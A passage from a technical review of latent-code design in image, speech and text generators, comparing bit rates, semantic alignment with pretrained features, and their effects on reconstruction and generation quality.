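None of these studies trains an ordered code with a diffusion decoder both with and without alignment and compares how well a probe can predict the object class from the first few tokens. The diffusion autoencoder, which had no pretrained target, is the best evidence that some separation would remain without alignment. But its 512 numbers determined the lighting as well as the person, and photographs of faces vary much less in subject than ImageNet images do.

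## Bit rates and added semantic supervision in current generators

Most current image generators use latent diffusion. An autoencoder first learns to compress each image into a code, which is a grid of latents, for example 32 × 32 positions with 32 numbers at each. A diffusion model, the generator, then learns the distribution of these codes. To make a new image, the generator turns random noise into a code, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the code into pixels.

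The code must hold enough information to reproduce an image, which PSNR and rFID measure, and the generator must be able to learn the code's distribution, which gFID reflects. Lowering the rate makes reconstruction worse but often makes the distribution easier to learn. A good gFID does not show that the code has become semantic, because a code without meaning can also be easy to generate.

### Counting the bits in a latent code

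The original latent diffusion model has a small KL penalty on its code, like a VAE. Its decoder loss is not a likelihood, however, so the rate and the distortion have different units, and designers set the weight between them by hand. Heek, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Latents (UL)*, a Google DeepMind paper, made the rate measurable. Their model works as follows:

1. The encoder maps an image to an exact code, and the model adds Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation of about 0.08 to every latent.
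2. A diffusion model, the prior, learns to turn pure noise into codes with exactly that amount of noise left in them.
3. A second diffusion model, the decoder, learns to reconstruct the image from the noisy code and a noisy version of the image.
4. The encoder, prior and decoder train together. The encoder and decoder then stay frozen while a new generator learns the distribution of the codes.

Fixed noise limits the capacity of each latent, as in Braithwaite and Kleijn's model. The prior measures how much of that capacity the code uses. At every noise level, it estimates the clean code from a noisy one, and its squared errors, weighted by how fast the signal-to-noise ratio changes, add up to an upper bound on the rate. For a single standard Gaussian latent with an ideal prior and a signal-to-noise ratio of 148 at the fixed noise level, the sum is ½ ln(1 + 148) = 2.5 nats, or 3.6 bits. A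 grid of 32 × 32 × 32 such latents could hold about 118,000 bits.

If the prior can predict a latent from the others, its errors are smaller and that latent adds fewer bits. Repeating information across latents therefore adds little to the rate, whereas with a β-VAE's fixed prior the rate includes the full total correlation. This difference removes one reason for the latents to be independent. Unified Latents also adds equally strong noise to every latent, so it lacks the uneven noise that gave ordinary VAEs their preferred axes. If the networks can undo a rotation of the code, nothing in the Unified Latents loss favours a code with one factor per latent.

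### What the loss factor controls

The decoder's squared error at each noise level has the weight

c / (1 + e^(λ − b))

Here λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio in the noisy image, b sets where the weight begins to fall, and c is the loss factor. Multiplying the decoder loss by c has the same effect as setting β to 1/c. Heek and colleagues mostly used loss factors between 1.3 and 1.7, which correspond to β between 0.77 and 0.59. They need β below 1 because, as Alemi and colleagues explained, a strong decoder otherwise tends to ignore the code.

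Moving a nat of information from the decoder into the code adds one nat to the rate and lowers the decoder loss by the weight at that noise level. In theory, the code should therefore hold the information wherever the weight exceeds 1, which happens when λ is below b + ln(c − 1). In practice, the decoder keeps some information even where the weight is slightly above 1. Raising c from 1.3 to 2.1 moves the limit up by 1.3, so the code includes detail with roughly 3.7 times less variance. As in the linear VAE, the strength of a pattern in the pixels determines whether the code includes it.

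Heek and colleagues trained autoencoders with five loss factors on 512 × 512-pixel ImageNet images, then fitted a small and a medium generator to each code.

| Loss factor | Bits per pixel | PSNR | rFID | gFID, small generator | gFID, medium generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.035 | 25.7 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.059 | 27.6 | 0.47 | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| 1.7 | 0.083 | 28.9 | 0.36 | 1.77 | 1.38 |
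| 1.9 | 0.101 | 29.6 | 0.31 | 2.02 | 1.45 |
| 2.1 | 0.116 | 30.1 | 0.27 | 2.38 | 1.58 |

From the top row to the bottom, the squared pixel error falls by almost two thirds, while the small generator's samples become much less realistic. The medium generator does best at 0.059 bits per pixel, and higher rates harm its samples less. The best rate therefore depends on the generator's size, as expected if extra bits simply give the generator more to learn. If lower-rate codes were better because they held more meaning, it is not obvious why a larger generator would do better with a higher-rate code.

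The rates are also far too high to force a code to keep only an image's subject matter. Even 0.035 bits per pixel comes to about 9,200 bits for the whole picture, equivalent to about 1,100 characters of plain text. Identifying one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes only 10 bits. At 0.035 bits per pixel, the reconstructions lost fine details such as small text. The words on a street sign may be the most meaningful thing in a photograph, but, like the shadow in the X-rays, they change few pixels.

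In text-to-image models trained on internal data, low rates again gave more realistic pictures, especially with small generators. At the lowest rates, however, the pictures matched their prompts slightly less well, even with small generators. Heek and colleagues suspect that giving the prompt to the decoder as well would help. If they are right, the code no longer carried some of what the prompt specified, and the decoder had to supply it without access to the prompt.

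The number of latents mattered much less than the measured rate. Going from 16 to 64 channels at each grid position left gFID between 1.60 and 1.77, although codes with 4 or 8 channels could not hold enough for good reconstructions. The choice of prior made a larger difference. With an ordinary Gaussian prior, the code needed 0.26 bits per dimension instead of 0.079 to reach about the same rFID, with both rates measured by a diffusion model, and gFID worsened from 1.4 to 2.5. Some of the increase in rate and gFID that seems to come from good reconstruction is therefore due to a prior that fits the codes badly.

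Heek and colleagues describe their control over the latents as interpretable, meaning that the rate can be read off in bits. They report no probe or disentanglement score and do not test what any latent represents. They also ask to what extent less informative latents just move part of the modelling to the decoder. In the extreme case, posterior collapse, the code is pure noise and therefore the easiest to generate.

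### Taking the semantics from a pretrained network

Another way to get semantic latents is to take them from a pretrained network. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) replaces the VAE's encoder with a frozen vision model such as DINOv2 and trains only a decoder to turn its features back into pixels. The resulting representation autoencoder (RAE) doesn't compress the features further. The paper presents their high dimension as a difficulty for the generator, but generators still learn faster from these features than from VAE latents.

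This fits poorly with the idea that a tight bottleneck makes latents semantic. DINOv2's features leave out a lot of the image because its training doesn't require them to keep every pixel, not because anyone tightened a rate constraint.

A less drastic option is to keep the VAE and align its latents with such features. *Exploring Representation-Aligned Latent Space for Better Generation* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) took the VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion and trained it for ten more passes through ImageNet. Small networks mapped its latents to DINOv2's features, for each patch and for the whole image, and an added loss penalised the mismatch. The training kept the ordinary reconstruction losses and the KL penalty.

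To check for semantics, they made two randomly altered versions of an image, encoded both and took the cosine similarity of the codes, a score they call semantic consistency.

| Alteration | Original VAE | Aligned VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Flip | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Blur | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Greyscale | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| All of these | 0.29 | 0.41 |

The score rises for every alteration, but it never compares different images, so an encoder that gave every picture the same code would score a perfect 1. A plot of ten ImageNet classes helps to rule this out, since the aligned codes form visible clusters by class and the original ones don't. Together, the score and the plot are reasonable evidence that alignment brought the codes of similar subjects closer together, though a linear probe would have been a clearer test.

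Generators improved as well. With the same architecture and number of training steps, the gFID of one mid-sized generator fell from 33.0 to 27.5. Reconstruction got worse, however. PSNR dropped from 25.7 to 23.5 (about two thirds more squared pixel error), and rFID rose slightly. Xu and colleagues conclude that better reconstruction does not necessarily lead to better generation.

They also varied the KL weight while keeping the alignment loss on, and an intermediate weight gave the best samples. With no KL penalty, the codes spread out too widely for the generator, and with a heavy one they crowded around the standard Gaussian, which left alignment less room to separate them. In this model, the rate penalty keeps the codes in a range the generator can handle, and DINOv2 supplies the semantic differences between images, which too strong a penalty can weaken. The evidence for these separate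 roles is indirect, because the experiment measured gFID and the spread of the codes, not semantic consistency.

### More readable at the same size

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Affine Tok*, looked for the semantic arrangement that most helps a generator. Given a noisy code, a diffusion model trained on squared error predicts the mean of the clean codes that could have produced it, and the decoder must turn that mean into an image.

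Suppose a noisy code could equally well come from a cat or a dog, and some semantic feature is 0 for cats and 1 for dogs. The best guess for the feature is 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25. But the generator averages the cat's code and the dog's code. If that average decodes to an image whose feature is 0.9, the expected error is 0.41. The extra 0.16 is (0.9 − 0.5)², the squared difference between the decoded image's feature and the average feature. Yu and colleagues prove that the error always splits into these two parts, the error of the best guess and this squared difference. They train their autoencoder, AffineTok, to make the second part small.

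AffineTok builds on RecTok, an earlier model that already learned from a pretrained vision model. Comparing the two therefore shows the effect of improving semantic supervision rather than adding it. Both codes have 128 channels at each position of the same grid.

| | RecTok | AffineTok |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 26.16 | 25.83 |
| rFID | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Linear-probe accuracy, latents averaged over the image | 62.3% | 72.6% |
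| gFID after 20 epochs | 4.44 | 3.28 |
| gFID after 600 epochs | 1.34 | 1.21 |

A linear probe's accuracy on object class rose by ten points, while the code stayed the same size and the reconstructions hardly changed. Yu and colleagues don't report the rates, but a large change in rate would probably have shown up in the PSNR. The extra supervision made the class easier for a simple classifier to read.

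They also propose a measure of the gap between the two averages that can be computed without training a generator. Across 14 autoencoders, it had a correlation of 0.96 with the gFID of a large generator. But it was only about 1% lower for AffineTok than for RecTok, so it can't account for much of the improvement in that comparison by itself.

### Keeping the detail in a second branch

Frozen semantic features make poor reconstructions, and in *DC-SAE*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that shrinking the code did not help generation either. They halved the resolution of each picture before passing it to DINOv2, so that every grid position covered 32 × 32 pixels instead of 16 × 16. The PSNR of the reconstructions was only about 15, and the generator's gFID after 80 epochs was 7.15. The RAE, with four times as many positions, has a PSNR of 19.2 and a gFID of 2.16. The smaller code was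 therefore not a purer semantic code that the generator could learn more easily.

The remedy adds a second encoder, trained from scratch on pixels with no penalty on its latents. The decoder receives both codes, but the pixel code is sometimes dropped during training so that the decoder has to use the semantic one. This resembles the two-stage remedies for blurred reconstructions, except that the structure comes from a pretrained network and one decoder is trained with both codes.

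With the same amount of training, a generator for the pixel code alone reached a gFID of 11.04, and one for the joint code reached 4.27. When Huang and colleagues masked the semantic code, reconstructions barely changed, but masking the pixel code ruined them. The pixel code therefore holds nearly everything needed to reconstruct the image, including whatever a person would recognise in it. Adding DINOv2's features still made generation much easier because, although they add little new information, they present some of what is already in the pixels in a form that a generator can use.

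Adding DINOv2's features to a separately trained autoencoder was less effective than joint training. Huang and colleagues trained a pixel autoencoder on its own and attached the semantic code afterwards. Its reconstructions were better than the joint model's (PSNR of 31.9 against 29.8), but its gFID was worse (5.64 against 4.02). An earlier version of the separate autoencoder, with about the same reconstruction quality as the joint model, had an only slightly better gFID of 5.40.

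The table compares these approaches on 256 × 256-pixel ImageNet images, with 16 × 16 pixels per grid position and generators trained for 80 epochs. VA-VAE is another VAE aligned with a vision model, and SVG adds a small detail branch to frozen features.

| | Source of the semantics | PSNR | rFID | gFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAE | frozen vision model | 19.2 | 0.62 | 2.16 |
| SVG | frozen model, small detail branch | 23.9 | 0.65 | 6.57 |
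| DC-SAE | frozen model, full pixel branch | 27.8 | 0.26 | 3.09 |
| VA-VAE | alignment during training | 28.0 | 0.28 | 5.96 |
| AffineTok | alignment during training | 25.8 | 0.49 | 1.86 |

The generators differ in size and design, so small gaps in gFID mean little. VA-VAE has a gFID of 4.29 in Yu and colleagues' comparison, after the same number of epochs. The RAE makes realistic pictures from a code that reconstructs images badly. AffineTok has a better gFID than the RAE and a PSNR more than six decibels higher, so better reconstruction doesn't have to make generation equally harder, and the arrangement of the code matters as well as its size.

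These models can't serve as examples of meaning emerging from compression, and neither can the ordered tokenizers aligned with DINOv2, because all of them were trained with added semantic supervision. A rate limit might still produce semantic latents by itself. Developers add supervision because it gives better pictures sooner, and they rarely train the comparison models that would show whether the rate limit is enough. A test of emergence has to leave out the supervision, vary the rate and look for a kind of meaning that people agree on.

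### Speech without a transcript

Speech nearly allows such a test, because most people would agree that the words carry much of a recording's meaning. Tishby and colleagues also used speech as their example when they introduced the information bottleneck. In *Scaling Speech Tokenizers with Diffusion Autoencoders*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model called SiTok on two million hours of speech. SiTok turns each second of sound into 12.5 tokens. Each token takes one of 65,536 values, or 16 bits, so the code holds at most 200 bits per second. A diffusion decoder reconstructs the sound's spectrogram, a chart of its frequencies over time.

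This rate is high enough to encode the spoken words. At 150 words per minute, with six characters per word including the space and 4.8 bits per character, a plain transcript takes about 70 bits per second, and a good text compressor would need far fewer. If a tight rate limit favoured the shortest description of what matters, the transcript should be among the first things encoded.

Wang and colleagues argue instead that a model trained to minimise a deterministic reconstruction loss under heavy compression often favours "low-level signal details over linguistically meaningful structure". Their model therefore has a second, smaller decoder that is trained to predict the transcript from the tokens. Its loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), compares the predicted text with the transcript without requiring the timing of each letter.

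They trained the model with and without this loss at three token rates. The table gives word error rates in per cent. A speech recogniser transcribed the decoded sound for the reconstructions, while a language model learned to produce the text directly from the tokens.

| Tokens per second | Reconstruction, no transcripts | Reconstruction, with transcripts | Tokens, no transcripts | Tokens, with transcripts |
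|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 33.0 | 4.1 | 29.4 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 7.3 | 4.5 |

The recogniser's error on the original recordings was 2.1%. Without transcripts in training, about a third of the words came out wrong at the tightest rate, 200 bits per second, and the error fell steadily as the limit loosened. Training with transcripts kept the words almost intact at the same rate, so insufficient capacity did not cause the errors.

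Raising the weight of the transcript loss from 0 to just 0.02 cut the reconstruction error from 33.0% to 5.1%. The best weight was 0.1. At a weight of 1, the error rose to 10.1%, perhaps because the code then lost too much of the sound. The rate still mattered with supervision, as the error was 23.0% at only 6.25 tokens per second.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is less well supported than their result. The unsupervised tokens were also worse at preserving the speaker's voice, which they should have been relatively good at if they had favoured details of the signal over language. At 12.5 tokens per second, the similarity between the original and reconstructed voices was 0.50 without transcripts and 0.64 with them. The unsupervised tokens were worse for recognising speakers and emotions as well. The unsupervised model seems to have used its bits badly in general, so transcripts may have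 helped training find a better code overall rather than moving bits from sound to language.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of deterministic losses, because all the models in the table have a diffusion decoder. Wang and colleagues say that in preliminary work both kinds of decoder gave poor intelligibility without transcripts, but they report figures only for the diffusion version. With transcripts, the reconstruction error was 4.1% for the diffusion decoder and 4.7% for a deterministic one, and the errors from the tokens were 5.0% and 6.1%. The type of decoder therefore matters somewhat, but the transcripts make most of the difference at this rate.

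### Text and the prediction of hidden words

Supervision doesn't have to come from labels such as transcripts. *Cola2* (Guo, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a ByteDance language model that first generates a compressed code and then the words. An encoder divides the text into spans averaging two tokens and represents each span as one latent vector of 64 numbers. A diffusion model learns to generate the next vectors, and a decoder turns them into text.

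The researchers tested design choices on LAMBADA, a task in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage. Accuracy was 15.7% with an encoder trained only to allow reconstruction. They then added a second task, in which the model had to predict words hidden from the encoder, and two versions of it raised accuracy to 25.2% and 26.5%.

The encoder can't copy a word it hasn't seen, so its latents help only if they carry information about the surrounding text that makes the missing word more likely. To check that the code itself improved, Guo and colleagues ran the comparison with the encoder frozen, so that only the decoder could learn from the new task. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 31.1% with the encoder frozen, and reached 35.2% when the encoder could learn as well.

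As in the grammar experiments, the extra target comes from the data themselves. Reconstruction alone did not produce latents this useful, even though these codes lose little information. In a later series of runs, the decoder recovered more than 99.5% of the tokens. Discarding information evidently does not explain why some codes were more useful than others.

Stronger compression lowered accuracy from 32.3% with two tokens per latent to 26.9% with three and 25.2% with four, using the best settings found at each level. In another comparison, however, a model with two tokens per latent scored slightly higher than an uncompressed model, 29.4% against 28.7%. The way the text was divided had a much larger effect. At the same compression, spans that followed the content scored 8.2 points higher than spans of fixed length. Limiting the width of each latent also helped. Accuracy was 32.3% with 64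 numbers per latent but 14.5% with 512, which Guo and colleagues attribute to wider latents being harder for the diffusion model to learn.

The decoder uses information from the latents. In one test, removing the latents lowered accuracy from 46.5% to 41.2%, and shuffling them between positions lowered it to 34.3%. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the decoder's direct processing of the text. No one probed the latents for topic, grammar or any other human-interpretable property.

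Guo and colleagues also found that a code can be easy to model without being meaningful. They compared an encoder trained only on the text with one also trained on the diffusion model's loss. The second was 2.2 points ahead after 20,000 steps but 1.0 point behind after 140,000. They explain this with a small example in which a code places two equally common meanings at separate points, with some noise around each. Moving both points to zero leaves a single Gaussian cloud, which can be easier for a diffusion model to fit, but the code no longer distinguishes the meanings.

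Unified Latents does let its prior shape the encoder, and the encoder could take the same shortcut. However, the prior's loss is a bound on the rate in nats, and the loss factor sets how much each nat must reduce the decoder loss to be worth keeping. A designer can therefore see when the code is losing information and adjust the loss factor to keep more. The diffusion loss in Cola2 is a squared error, which provides no such conversion between information and decoder loss. Guo and colleagues therefore stop the diffusion loss from shaping the encoder, so that what it keeps depends only on the words.
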